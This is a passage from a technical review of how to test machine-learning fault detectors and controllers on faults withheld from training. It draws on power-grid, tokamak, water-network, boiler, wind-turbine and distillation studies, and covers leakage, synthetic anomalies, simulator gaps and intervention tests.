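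The remedy is to put each event wholly on one side of the split. Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, trained a model to reconstruct the flow inside a cavity from the motion of its lid, and assigned each of 4,937 simulated lid histories as a whole to training, validation or testing. Altered copies of an event also need to stay on the same side as the original. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, obtained twelve training samples from each simulation of a fusion machine by computing what sensors would measure at twelve angles around it. They avoided leakage by testing only on real recordings, but a random split of the simulated samples would have put near-duplicates on both sides.

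A test can be easy even when the training and test sets are cleanly split. The lid histories in the cavity test set were generated by the same random process as those in the training set, so the test measured interpolation.

Scaling can also leak information about withheld faults into training. Training programs usually rescale each sensor's readings first, for instance by clipping extreme values. Suppose water flows in the training data range from 68 to 136 kg/s, and the program raises anything lower to 68. If a withheld fault cuts the flow to 50 kg/s, the model receives 68, which looks healthy. If the engineers had computed the clipping limits from all the data, including the withheld fault, the model would have received 50 and might have passed. The test would then have missed a weakness that would later appear in the plant. Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this by fitting their scaling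 to the training data alone.

Engineers can easily tune a detector on the withheld fault by accident. A detector computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which the engineers must choose. If they try several thresholds and keep the one that works best on the withheld fault, that fault no longer tests how the detector handles faults it wasn't tuned on. The same happens if they redesign the model after a disappointing result and test it on the same fault again. They need three sets of faults: one for training, one for setting thresholds and comparing designs, and one reserved for the final test. Even then, a threshold that suits the known faults may not suit a new one. Kobayashi and colleagues set aside 154 heat-exchanger simulations to calibrate their model's error ranges, and they warn that the calibration holds for similar conditions but not under arbitrary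 shifts.

Withheld faults can also get back into training through simulation. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of models that combine machine learning with known physics to diagnose faults and predict wear. These models consistently made better predictions than conventional ones, but the review concludes that some claims to have reduced the well-known weaknesses of data-driven models, including poor generalisation, lack sufficient evidence. Better predictions alone don't show that a model generalises better, since it can improve on familiar cases without getting any better at extrapolation.

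One of the review's four classes of method adds physics through the training data, which can include simulated faults. A model trained on hundreds of simulated pump failures may well recognise the plant's first real one. This is useful, but it can be mistaken for an ability to generalise to faults the model wasn't trained on. To test how the model handles a fault that nobody thought to simulate, engineers have to withhold a group of faults from both the simulator's output and the plant's records.

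### A new fault on a power grid

Arowolo and colleagues withheld single faults and then whole locations, on the simulated 68-node grid. Each of their 22 faults is a short circuit at one node, or bus, which ends after 0.1 seconds when protective equipment disconnects a line. To label a state of the grid, a program simulates the ten seconds after the fault and finds Δ, the largest angle in degrees between any two generators, which normally turn in step. It then computes

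TSI = (360 − Δ) / (360 + Δ)

A positive index means the grid stays stable, so the state is secure. An angle of 120 degrees gives an index of 0.5, and an angle of 400 degrees gives −0.05. The security boundary for a fault separates the pre-fault states with a positive index from the rest.

This boundary shifts when the fault is moved, even if the grid's state beforehand is the same. During a short circuit, nearby generators speed up because they cannot deliver their power, and afterwards the remaining lines have to pull them back into step. How much the generators speed up depends largely on where the fault is and how long it lasts, while the strength of the pull depends on which lines are left. The grid survives one fault at bus 62 in 99 per cent of the simulated states, but one at bus 29 in only 9 per cent. A model that reused the bus 62 answers at bus 29 would therefore be wrong at least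 90 per cent of the time.

The model therefore needs a description of the fault. The simplest is a row of 22 switches, one for each fault. A withheld fault then turns on a switch that was always off in training, so the model has learned nothing about what that switch means. Arowolo and colleagues instead described each fault by eight numbers, the electrical distances from the faulted bus to eight reference buses. The distance between buses i and j is

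d = | z_ii + z_jj − z_ij − z_ji |

where each z is an entry in the grid's impedance matrix. An engineer can compute these distances from the layout without simulating a fault, and they let the model interpolate between known faults. Two faults at the same bus get the same coordinates even if they end with the loss of different lines. A second version of the description therefore adds eight numbers for how far the distances change when the line goes.

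The classifier was a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on 100 million synthetic tables. It takes labelled examples as input instead of being retrained on them, so withholding a fault here means leaving it out of those examples. The table shows results for the withheld cases when the model was given the longer description. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of secure and insecure states that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

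| Test by Arowolo and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Insecure states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| Withheld fault, with 10 labelled examples of it | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Withheld location, with 10 labelled examples of the new fault | 80.0% | 78.2% |

The score fell by six or seven points with each step away from the training data. Part of the first drop may be due to having fewer labelled examples, since the model had 26,400 in the test on known faults and about 10,000 in the other two.

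The ten labelled examples take about two seconds to compute, so an operator who knows which fault to worry about can easily get them. But an operator can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and without examples the model still depends on a known fault at the same bus. Arowolo and colleagues argue that ten examples are enough because they indicate roughly what share of states is secure, and the model can shift its boundary to match. This shift corrects the overall rate, which is easier than locating the new boundary.

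Their list of faults also shows why the middle row of the table is higher than the bottom one. For 20 of the 22 faults, another fault at the same bus stayed in training, and the two were often nearly alike. The grid survived the two faults at bus 23 in 90 and 89 per cent of states, and both of those at bus 25 in 30 per cent. Even withholding every fault at a bus leaves some related faults in training. One fault at bus 25 and one at bus 54 both end with the loss of the line between those buses, so a model trained without the faults at bus 25 has still trained on a fault that removes the same line.

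The study also shows how much tuning on the withheld fault can raise a score. For comparison, Arowolo and colleagues adapted a classifier from one known fault to each withheld one. When they chose the electrically nearest known fault, as an operator could, balanced accuracy was 82.7 per cent for withheld faults and 74.1 per cent for withheld locations. When they used the withheld fault's labels to choose the known fault that worked best, the figures were 87.7 and 85.2 per cent. They present the second version only as an upper bound, because nobody could deploy it. Reporting only the higher figures would have overstated the method's accuracy by 5 percentage points for withheld faults and by 11 for withheld locations, where choosing a known fault is harder.

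All 22 faults were short circuits of one type and one duration, on one grid. The scores therefore measure performance on faults at new locations, but not on longer faults, other kinds of fault or other grids.

### Plants that the model has never seen

Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection*, withheld whole plants from training. They trained a cyberattack detector on C-Town, a benchmark water-supply network with 128 nodes, and tested it on three other networks. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are genuine and the share of attacks detected, was 0.979 on C-Town. Without retraining, it was 0.938 on D-Town, 0.925 on L-Town and 0.912 on Modena. Further training on a tenth of each new network's data raised all three scores to between 0.957 and 0.969.

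The detector's inputs explain part of this success. At each junction, it receives the imbalance

| inflow − outflow − demand | / inflow

If 50 litres per second enter a junction, 30 leave through other pipes and customers are expected to draw 15, then 5 litres per second are unaccounted for. The imbalance is 5/50, or 0.1, regardless of the network's size. When the inputs were only raw sensor readings, F1 on the new networks fell to 0.83–0.87.

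Homaei and colleagues give two caveats. The detector still uses the new network's layout, along with approximate pipe properties and customer demands. The attacks on the new networks, such as altered flows and pump shutdowns, also resembled those on C-Town. The scores therefore don't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack, even on C-Town.

Fusion researchers have to test models on machines withheld from training. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the confinement collapses in a fraction of a second, and the heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. A predictor that warns in time can trigger countermeasures, so it is a decision model. According to *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (2023), ITER, the large international tokamak under construction,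 can let no more than 1 per cent of its experiments end in a disruption. ITER has no operating records yet, so its first predictor will have to come from other machines. The same paper describes one of the earliest attempts at such a transfer, in which a model was 90 per cent accurate on its own machine but never more than 70 per cent accurate on another.

Spangher, Bonotto and colleagues (2025) built DisruptionBench, a benchmark that makes such tests easier to compare. It uses records from three tokamaks, Alcator C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST. In its nine tasks, a model trains on no data, a little data or plenty of data from the machine on which it will be tested. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen disruptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC for a model trained and tested on the same machine was 0.97,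 from a type of convolutional network on C-Mod. In some transfers to a machine with little training data, two other models beat that network, so choosing a model by its score on one machine could mean choosing the wrong one for another.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to keep a split clean. *Disruption Bench*, a reader's online notes on a paper about it, reports that the clipping limits were set using the values of all shots combined (a shot is one run of the machine). If that included the test shots, it is the scaling error described above. *Disruption Bench* also points out that the instruments sampled more often just before a disruption but not before the end of a shot without one, so a model could learn to predict a disruption whenever sampling speeds up. The benchmark puts all signals on a uniform 5-millisecond grid by repeating the last known value, but this may not hide the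 difference in sampling, because a densely sampled signal repeats each value fewer times. Testing on a withheld machine would expose this shortcut only if that machine's data lacked the same difference.

According to the notes, the next generation of machines will need models that catch 95 per cent of disruptions with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. At that false-alarm rate, the best models caught about 77 per cent of disruptions on a machine left out of training.

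Results from two Chinese tokamaks, the small J-TEXT and the larger EAST, show that disruption prediction on a new machine depends heavily on the model's inputs and on having a few shots from that machine. In a conference poster, Shen reported an AUC of 0.642 on EAST when the model had no EAST shots to train on. Adding 110 EAST shots, ten of them disruptive, raised it to 0.764. Using the labels of those 110 shots to align the two machines' data raised it to 0.890, compared with 0.936 from a full set of 1,896 EAST shots. A summary of the work, *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided*, gives an AUC of about 0.9 with no EAST training shots, after Shen improved the data and chose inputs that reflect more of the physics. The earlier scores also came from EAST, so that machine may have influenced these improvements, and Shen lists tests on more tokamaks as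 future work.

An AUC of 0.9 can still mean many false alarms. In this case, the predictor caught 90 per cent of disruptions and raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of quiet shots. If one shot in a hundred were heading for a disruption, a thousand shots would produce 9 correct warnings and 297 false ones. A high AUC also shows only that a good alarm threshold exists, not where it is, and finding it on a new machine takes labelled shots from that machine.

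Liu and colleagues transferred a disruption predictor in the opposite direction, from EAST to J-TEXT. The machines differ a good deal. The plasma ring has a radius of 1.85 metres in EAST and 1.05 metres in J-TEXT, and shots last about ten seconds in EAST and less than one second in J-TEXT. On EAST, the predictor caught 91 per cent of disruptions with 10 per cent false alarms. The table shows its results on 1,596 J-TEXT shots, 296 of them disruptive. The last column averages the share of disruptions caught and the share of non-disruptive shots that raised no alarm.

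| Training in Liu and colleagues' study | Disruptions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST shots only | 99% | 91% | 26% | 54.0% |
| With pretraining on unlabelled EAST signals | 79% | 56% | 50% | 61.5% |
| With pretraining and raw simulated J-TEXT signals | 92% | 73% | 39% | 59.5% |
| With pretraining and adapted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% | 62.0% |

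The model trained only on labelled EAST shots caught 99 per cent of the J-TEXT disruptions because it raised an alarm for almost every J-TEXT shot. It helped to pretrain the network on 18 million unlabelled EAST segments, teaching it to match magnetic signals with the other measurements from the same moment. Simulated J-TEXT signals made the predictor less accurate until Liu and colleagues adjusted them to match the average frequency spectrum of real EAST signals before disruptions.

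Accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which Liu and colleagues present as the gain from the adapted signals, but balanced accuracy barely changed. The final model raised about 143 fewer false alarms than the pretrained model and missed about 30 more disruptions. Accuracy still rose because the test set has more than four non-disruptive shots for every disruptive one. A predictor that never raised an alarm would have been 81 per cent accurate. For a machine that a single disruption can damage, the pretrained model without simulated signals might be the better choice.

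It is also unclear what Liu and colleagues mean by "zero-shot", their term for the test. They used no labelled J-TEXT disruptions, but they did use simulated ones, and one of their alignment steps compares the simulated signals with features from J-TEXT experiments. Anyone judging the result needs to know which J-TEXT shots supplied those features, and whether any of them were among the 1,596 in the test. The same step would not be possible for ITER before it starts operating, because there would be no shots to take features from.

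The water detector lost 4 to 7 per cent of its F1 on new plants, while the EAST predictor fell from about 90 per cent balanced accuracy to little better than guessing before it had any help. The measures differ, but the two tokamaks also differed more from each other than the water networks did. Every water network obeys the same flow balance at each junction, the detector had the network's layout, and the attacks were of familiar kinds. Between the tokamaks, the size, the sensors and the time scale of the warning signs all changed.

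### Judging how far away the withheld case was

A good score on a withheld case supports a claim about other cases at a similar distance from the training data. Readers therefore have to estimate that distance, and there is no single way to do it. Comparing sensor readings works when a fault pushes them out of their usual range. It doesn't work for the grid, where the pre-fault states for all 22 faults came from the same sampling procedure, so the readings had the same distribution for every fault even though the boundary moved a long way. A better measure there is how often the right answer for the withheld fault differs from that for the most similar fault in training.

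A simple baseline that finds the most similar known fault and copies the answer for that fault gives the same information with less effort. If the baseline scores almost as well as the model under test, the withheld fault was close to the training data, and the model's good score is weak evidence of structural extrapolation. The score is much stronger evidence if the baseline fails and the model succeeds.

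A reader also needs a list of everything the model received from the withheld case, including the plant's layout, labelled examples, unlabelled signals, scaling figures and simulated versions of the fault. Each of these makes the withheld case less new to the model. That is fair if the operator will have the same help when the real fault occurs. A grid operator can simulate ten examples of a fault on a watch list, but a boiler operator whose pipe has just split has no examples.

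Testing a controller at several distances from its training conditions is more informative than testing it at one. Suppose a boiler controller has trained on pump losses of up to 10 per cent, and it keeps the steam within its limit in 97 per cent of tests at a 15 per cent loss, 96 per cent at 20 and 94 per cent at 25. It will probably still do fairly well at 30. If the figures are instead 97, 96 and 60, performance drops sharply somewhere between 20 and 25 per cent, and the engineers should find out where before a loss that large occurs in operation. Neither set of figures is evidence about how the controller would handle a split pipe, which is a different kind of fault.

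## Making synthetic anomalies that test the right thing

Engineers can withhold a fault from training only if somebody has recorded it, and most plants have records of very few faults. To test a controller on more, engineers have to make anomalies themselves. They can weaken or break a component in a simulator and let it compute the readings. They can also alter some numbers in a real recording, or train a model to generate examples that lie just outside normal operation. Any of these methods may leave a trace in the synthetic anomaly, and a model that detects the trace can pass the test without having learned anything about the plant's limits.

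### One pump fault, made in two ways

In the boiler's pump fault, the water flow falls from 102 to 80 kg/s while the boiler burns 6 kg/s of fuel. The easiest way to imitate this is to subtract 22 from every water reading in an hour of normal records, but the steam readings then still come from a healthy boiler. With 80 kg/s of water, the energy balance gives a steam enthalpy of 4,461 kJ/kg, while the recorded value is 3,733. A program can calculate the recorded enthalpy from the steam's temperature and pressure, compare it with the value implied by the two flows, and detect the anomaly from the gap of 728, without any information about the limit of 3,900.

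Reducing the pump's output in a simulator takes more work, because the simulator has to be built and matched to the plant. The simulator then recalculates every reading that depends on the water flow, so the steam settles at 4,461 and the gap closes. A thermometer would eventually show this fault, but only once the steam is too hot. To act sooner, a model has to represent how the two flows together determine the heat in the steam.

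| Anomaly at 6 kg/s of fuel | Water meter (kg/s) | Water reaching boiler (kg/s) | Measured steam (kJ/kg) | Measured steam minus value implied by the meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 102 | 3,733 | 0 |
| 22 subtracted from recorded water flow | 80 | 102 | 3,733 | −728 |
| Weak pump in a simulator | 80 | 80 | 4,461 | 0 |
| Split pipe after the meter, in a simulator | 102 | 80 | 4,461 | +728 |

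These are the values after the system has settled. Just after a real pump weakens, the water flow has dropped but the steam has not yet heated up, so the readings look like those in the altered recording. The gap then shrinks in the real fault but lasts the whole hour in the altered recording.

As the split pipe shows, a real leak after the meter also produces a gap, so a gap does not always mean that the anomaly was badly made. Before using a synthetic fault, engineers should therefore work out which balances the real fault would upset and check that the synthetic version upsets those and no others.

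Altering one reading in a recording can imitate a sensor fault only if the controller doesn't use that sensor. Suppose the water meter starts to read 10 per cent high. Altering the recording gives a displayed flow of 112 kg/s and leaves the steam at a safe 3,733. In the real plant, the controller would cut the water until the meter showed its normal 102 again, and the steam would overheat, rising to 3,998.

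A recording doesn't change in response to a controller's commands, so altered recordings can test an alarm or a single recommendation, but not how a controller behaves over time in a closed loop.

### How a controller hides a fault

Milder pump wear is harder to find because the controller compensates for it. Suppose the pump normally runs at 80 per cent of full speed to deliver 102 kg/s, and its flow is proportional to its speed. If wear reduces the flow at any given speed by 10 per cent, the controller raises the speed to 89 per cent, which restores the flow to 102. The steam also looks normal, and only the speed command has changed. At 20 per cent wear, the pump must run at full speed to deliver 102. At 25 per cent, full speed delivers only 95.6 kg/s, and the steam reaches 3,910, just over the limit.

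As a boiler's pump wears, the controller compensates by running it faster, so an alarm that monitors only the flow and the steam gives no warning until the pump reaches full speed. Very little further wear then takes the boiler past its limit. A realistic test of this fault needs the controller running inside the simulator while the wear develops, the pump's speed among the learned model's inputs, and some cases in which the pump has already reached full speed. The test should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as an alarm on unusually high pump speed. If the rule does as well, the test provides little evidence that the learned model is useful.

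#### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

The best-known setting for studying masked faults is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a challenge problem for control engineers. *Three-layer Approach to Detect Anomalies in Industrial Environments based on Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper turn four reactants into two products, G and H. The simulator outputs 41 measurements and 11 actuator settings. Its numbered disturbances, IDV 1 to IDV 21, include sudden steps, random variation, slow drift and sticking valves.

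In *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) compared 27 deep-learning detectors on a benchmark that they said had been a standard test for nearly three decades. A shared list of disturbances makes results easy to compare, but it also lets developers tune new methods to disturbances they already know, so a high score is weak evidence of how a method will perform on unfamiliar ones.

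The layout of the test data can inflate scores as well. In the runs that *Process monitoring based on orthogonal locality preserving projection with maximum likelihood estimation* (2020) used, the first 160 samples are normal and the next 800 are faulty. A detector that raised an alarm at every sample would have an F1 score of 0.91. A model that received the time since the start of the run could do even better by learning when the fault begins. Testers can avoid both problems by varying the start time and including long runs without a fault. They should also vary the plant's operating mode, since *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another.

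In *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) used the benchmark to study masking directly. They simulated ten runs of normal operation, ten with a loss of reactant A (IDV 6) and ten with a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water (IDV 4). Each run lasted ten hours. The plant is unstable without its controllers, so they left the controllers on and added a small random signal to the target for the purge gas flow. They then computed how the reactor pressure, the position of the cooling-water valve and the share of product G responded to that signal.

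They first looked at the responses one at a time. From the normal runs, they calculated a band that should contain 95 per cent of healthy responses. In the example they plotted, the loss of reactant A was severe, but the pressure and valve responses both stayed inside their bands, so an alarm on either would not have gone off.

Next, they joined the three responses from each run into one vector and tested whether vectors from different conditions lay farther apart than vectors from the same condition. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Against normal operation, F was 3.86 for the feed loss, a clear separation, and 0.10 for the cooling-water step, which could not be distinguished from normal operation.

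The study is good evidence against monitoring each reading separately. It is weaker evidence that plants need a new method, because principal component analysis, a standard one, also flagged the feed loss. Principal component analysis learns the usual correlations between readings and measures how far new readings depart from them. The new test compares groups of finished runs whose conditions are already known, so it can't raise an alarm during operation. Lippi and colleagues tried only two disturbances and acknowledge that ten runs per condition is a small sample.

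Lippi and colleagues count the cooling-water result as a false alarm avoided. It is less reassuring as a safety test, because the controller compensated by opening the cooling valve further, which leaves less cooling in reserve, much like the worn pump running near full speed. Their calculation removes the constant part of each signal, so a valve that settles at a new position barely affects the result, even though an operator would probably want to know about it.

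### Altering recordings from a real wind turbine

*Investigating lab-scaled offshore wind aerodynamic testing failure* (Alkarem, Ammerman and colleagues, 2025) covers both altered recordings and a real accident from the same machine, a 1:50 scale model of a 5-megawatt wind turbine. During a test run, an operator mistakenly triggered an emergency stop on the generator. The rotor sped up unrestrained, and a blade struck the tower within four seconds.

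A neural network trained on a healthy recording predicted the next values of eight signals: the rotor's speed and torque, and three forces and three bending moments at the base of the tower. The network worked on principal components, which are weighted combinations of the signals that capture most of their variation. An alarm went off when the prediction error and its rate of increase both exceeded their highest values in the healthy recording.

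One test used synthetic anomalies made by amplifying one signal, the tower's fore-and-aft bending moment, in a second healthy recording. The amplification began at 225 seconds, peaked at 250 and ended at 275, and was applied at three different strengths. The detector raised no false alarms on the unaltered recording and detected the altered versions, generally sooner when the amplification was stronger.

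This method takes little work and keeps the noise of a real machine, which simulators often lack. But it breaks the relation between the altered signal and the other signals. If the wind really pushed harder on the rotor, the fore-and-aft force at the base of the tower would rise along with the bending moment. In the altered recordings only the moment rises, so a program that monitored the ratio of the two could catch the anomaly without a neural network.

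Which detector scores best can also depend on which signal is altered. The version that used only the first principal component had an F1 score 43 per cent higher than the one that used several. Alkarem and colleagues point out that detecting an anomaly in a signal with little weight in the first component would probably require the additional components. Testers who alter a single signal should therefore repeat the test with each of the others.

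The accident was a more demanding test, because the rotor was already turning 51 per cent faster than in the training data. The detector raised its alarm before the blade hit the tower. However, in the version with one component, the unfamiliar speed had pushed the prediction error past its threshold before the fault began, and only the condition on the rate of increase prevented a false alarm. The altered recordings could not have revealed this weakness, because their rotor speed was only 12 per cent below that in the training data. Alkarem and colleagues compared three alarm rules on these same recordings before recommending the one that requires both conditions, and we can't tell from a single accident how well that rule would work on another.

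### Anomalies from a learned generator

A learned generator needs no simulator and no examples of faults. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TPA-AD*, built one for the bearings of high-speed trains, where records of severe faults are scarce. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to reconstruct short windows of normal vibration data. Its reconstructions are slightly wrong even on normal windows.
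2. For each new anomaly, the program picks a target error from a range based on the largest errors on normal windows.
3. It exaggerates whatever the network failed to reproduce, by repeatedly applying the rule: new window = window + step × (window − reconstruction). If the error overshoots the target, the sign of the step reverses.
4. It keeps the windows that end close to their targets, and balances them so that mild and strong deviations are equally common where possible.

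For example, if a reading is 1.00 and its reconstruction is 0.96, a step of 0.5 moves the reading away from the reconstruction by half the gap between them, to 1.02. The resulting window differs from normal ones in the ways that normal windows already differ most from their reconstructions.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on these windows and tested it on real faults. Its average AUC over eleven datasets was 0.967. To find out how much the generator contributed, they trained the same detector on other artificial anomalies. On data from a train's wheel assemblies, the AUC was 0.971 with the generator, 0.969 with ready-made templates such as trends and seasonal changes, and 0.842 with random disturbances. On data from a bearing that ran until it failed, random disturbances did slightly better than the generator, 0.991 against 0.989. The generator clearly beat random disturbances on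 the wheel data, which was harder, but its 0.002 lead over the templates could be chance because the comparison used a single random seed.

Generated windows have a serious weakness as test material. In one gearbox dataset, most of them deviated from normal in one dominant direction, while real faults deviated in several and many stayed close to normal. A detector tested only on the generated windows would therefore have looked better than it was. Wang and colleagues conclude that generated windows cannot fully replace real ones from complex faults.

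The generator also doesn't account for physical laws. It edits each sensor's signal separately, which does little harm with a single vibration sensor. On the boiler, it would change the fuel, water and steam readings independently and upset the energy balance, as subtracting 22 from the water readings did.

Readings just outside normal operation can still be within the plant's operating limits. Burning 6 kg/s of fuel with 120 kg/s of water never occurs in the boiler's records, but it is safe. A generator can therefore test whether a detector responds to unfamiliar readings, but engineers still have to calculate from the plant's limits which of those readings are dangerous.

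### Faults that the simulator leaves out

Simulators keep the readings consistent with one another, and they are useful when nobody has recorded the fault. Zachariadis and de Souza (2025), for example, used OpenFAST, an open-source wind-turbine simulator, to produce readings for a rotor fault. But a simulator can only produce readings for faults that its equations can represent.

Two studies of a laboratory distillation plant provide the best measure of how much a simulator can miss. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, ran 119 experiments and deliberately caused faults in many of them. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, then tried to reproduce the experiments in a simulator. They adjusted the simulator by hand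 to match a single normal run, and it predicted the course of other runs well. To add a fault, they only had to specify a start time, an end time and a changed setting.

The simulator could reproduce only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. It covered disturbances to settings such as the heating power, the pressure and the reflux, but had no equations for foaming in the column or for sensor noise and drift. This biases the simulated set, because the missing anomalies include the faults that add something new to the system, which are the hardest for a learned model to extrapolate to.

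The simulated faults also had flaws. The largest errors came when the pressure changed, mainly because the simulator did not include the pressure controller. Werner and colleagues changed settings only in straight ramps, partly to keep the calculation stable. A detector that learned to look for these ramps in training would do well on simulated faults but could fail on real ones.

The boiler simulator that Lee and colleagues used has a more basic gap because it returns no output above 3,900 kJ/kg. Every pump fault that breaks the limit is therefore outside its range.

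#### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

The problem is worst when the same simulator produces both the training data and the test, because the model learns the simulator's errors and scores better on the test for having learned them. The boiler simulator assumes that 90 per cent of the fuel's heat reaches the water. Suppose the true figure is 95 per cent. A controller trained in the simulator might settle on 16.5 times as much water as fuel, which gives simulated steam at 3,813. It would pass every simulated test for which holding this ratio is enough. In the real boiler, the same ratio would give steam at 3,965, which is over the limit even without a fault.

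Withholding a fault from training does not solve this. If engineers train on simulated meter faults and test on simulated pump faults, the fault is new to the model but the 90 per cent is not. A good result shows that the model can extrapolate from one part of the simulator to another. To judge whether it can extrapolate to the real boiler, engineers need separate evidence of how well the simulator describes that boiler under the fault.

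### A second simulator, a physical rig or a real incident

The easiest remedy is to test in a different simulator from the one used for training. Engineers can begin by varying the uncertain numbers in their existing simulator, for instance letting the share of heat that reaches the water range from 85 to 95 per cent. This would expose the controller that settled on a ratio of 16.5, but it would not add any missing equations. For that, engineers need a simulator that somebody else has built on different assumptions, which may be hard to find. Werner and colleagues say that most papers on simulating batch distillation use the same simplified column model as they do, so a second simulator could easily leave out the same equations.

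Data from a physical rig do not depend on a simulator's equations. Arweiler and colleagues built a plant with a two-litre vessel and a glass column, and recorded its sensors every second. They paired most of the faulty experiments with a fault-free one for comparison. Ferre, Arweiler and colleagues provide similar open data from a small continuous distillation plant. Rigs are slower and more expensive than simulations, and engineers can cause only faults that are safe. A fault may also develop differently in an industrial column than in a two-litre vessel.

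Detection methods have performed much worse on real equipment than on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Arweiler and colleagues report that methods with excellent results on the simulator gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on their rig. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) then tested 30 methods on data from two distillation processes in a pilot plant. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

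These comparisons don't isolate the effect of simulation, because the plants, the faults and the amount of training data also differed. The paired distillation data would allow a fairer test, since it includes real and simulated versions of many experiments. A team could train one detector and compare its scores on the two versions of the same fault. Werner and colleagues leave training and testing detectors to future work.

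Records of real incidents are the most convincing test material, and some are now public. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released labelled data from a working process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. They also checked whether a trivial method could find the anomalies, a check that would improve any synthetic test set. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides real wind turbine records that lead up to faults, with normal records for comparison.

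Such a record is easy to replay to a detector, but replaying it to a controller has the same drawback as an altered recording, because the record can't respond to the new controller's commands. Engineers can avoid this by rebuilding the incident in a simulator, as Werner and colleagues did with their 36 anomalies. They first run it with the original controller and check that the simulated readings match the record. Then they run it again with the learned controller, whose commands can now change the outcome. This tests the learned controller in a closed loop on a fault that really happened, but it works only for incidents that the simulator can reproduce.

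## Telling a learned physical constraint from a correlation between sensors

Suppose engineers withhold one fault from training, a fuel valve that sticks open, and the model then detects it. The fuel flow has risen to 9.5 kg/s while the water flow stays at 136 kg/s, so the steam's enthalpy is rising toward 4,229 kJ/kg, well past the limit of 3,900. The model may have raised the alarm because the water flow is only 14.3 times the fuel flow, when safety requires at least 16, or because the fuel flow never exceeded 8 kg/s in the training records. Repeating the test with the same fault would not show which rule the model used.

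A withheld anomaly can distinguish two rules only if they give different results for it. The weak pump distinguishes these two because it leaves the fuel flow in its usual range. But a network with millions of weights could contain many other rules, and nobody can list and check them all. Failure to detect an anomaly is also ambiguous, since even a model that has learned the minimum ratio exactly will miss a split pipe.

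To test more directly whether a model has learned the physical relation, testers can change one variable by hand, have the model output a different quantity that the same law determines, rescale a number in its input, or give it unfamiliar cases without faults.

### Changing one variable by hand

As with the distillation column, records of normal operation often can't show which quantity drives which, but deliberately changing one of them can. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled rigs built for such experiments.

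One of the rigs is a tunnel with a lamp at one end. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light, which passes through two polarising filters on motorised mounts. Sensors before, between and after the filters measure infrared and visible light. The computer can also change sensor settings, such as exposure time. The physics is simple enough that the builders know which settings affect which readings.

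Gamella and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 100 measurements to predict the infrared reading at the sensor nearest the lamp, using five sets of predictors. The last column of the table follows from the layout of the tunnel.

| Predictors | Role in the physics | Changes that should upset the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red setting | One of three causes | Green or blue setting |
| Red and green settings | Two of three causes | Blue setting |
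| Red, green and blue settings | All three causes | None of those tried |
| All three settings, plus visible light at the same sensor | Causes and one effect | Exposure time of that visible-light reading |
| The other five light readings | Effects only | Exposure times, filter angle |

They then changed the colours, the exposure times of four of the readings and the angle of one filter, and took 1,000 new measurements after each change. Under the original conditions, the models that used other light readings had smaller errors than the model that used only the three colour settings. But they did worse whenever a change directly or indirectly affected one of those readings. The three-colour model was the most stable across all the changes.

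The visible-light reading is a good predictor of the infrared reading because the same lamp lights both sensors. A longer exposure raises the visible-light reading without adding light, so a model that depends on that reading predicts an increase in infrared that never happens. In the boiler, a drifting water meter could mislead a model that relies on it in the same way.

A model with a stable error can still be inaccurate. Gamella and colleagues also tested a nearly useless baseline that always predicted the average reading. Its error stayed constant under every change except those to the colours. Testers should therefore require a model to be accurate both before and after the change.

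Even a small intervention can expose a weakness. In the other rig, a wind tunnel, a neural network estimated how far a hatch was open from the pressure curve that followed a short burst of the fan. It had trained on 4,000 curves for which the barometer took four readings per measurement. It failed when the barometer took eight, although this made the measurements more precise and changed nothing about the hatch or the air. Replacing a sensor with a better one could cause a similar failure in a plant.

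Gamella and colleagues also tested whether software could work out the causes from existing records, without an experiment. On a time series from the wind tunnel, an algorithm designed for such data recovered the known causes about as well as random guessing.

The main limit of an intervention test is that it covers only the changes somebody makes. In the light tunnel, nobody changed the exposure time of the infrared reading that the models were predicting. Changing it would have caused errors in the three-colour model too, because that model had no input for exposure time. A split pipe would cause the same problem for a boiler model that has no input for lost water.

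In a working plant, if an operator cuts the water while the old controller is in automatic mode, the controller restores it, so the operator has to switch that loop to manual or change its target. Any change must also be small enough to be safe, so it tests the relation only near the conditions in the model's training data.

### Asking for another quantity that the law determines

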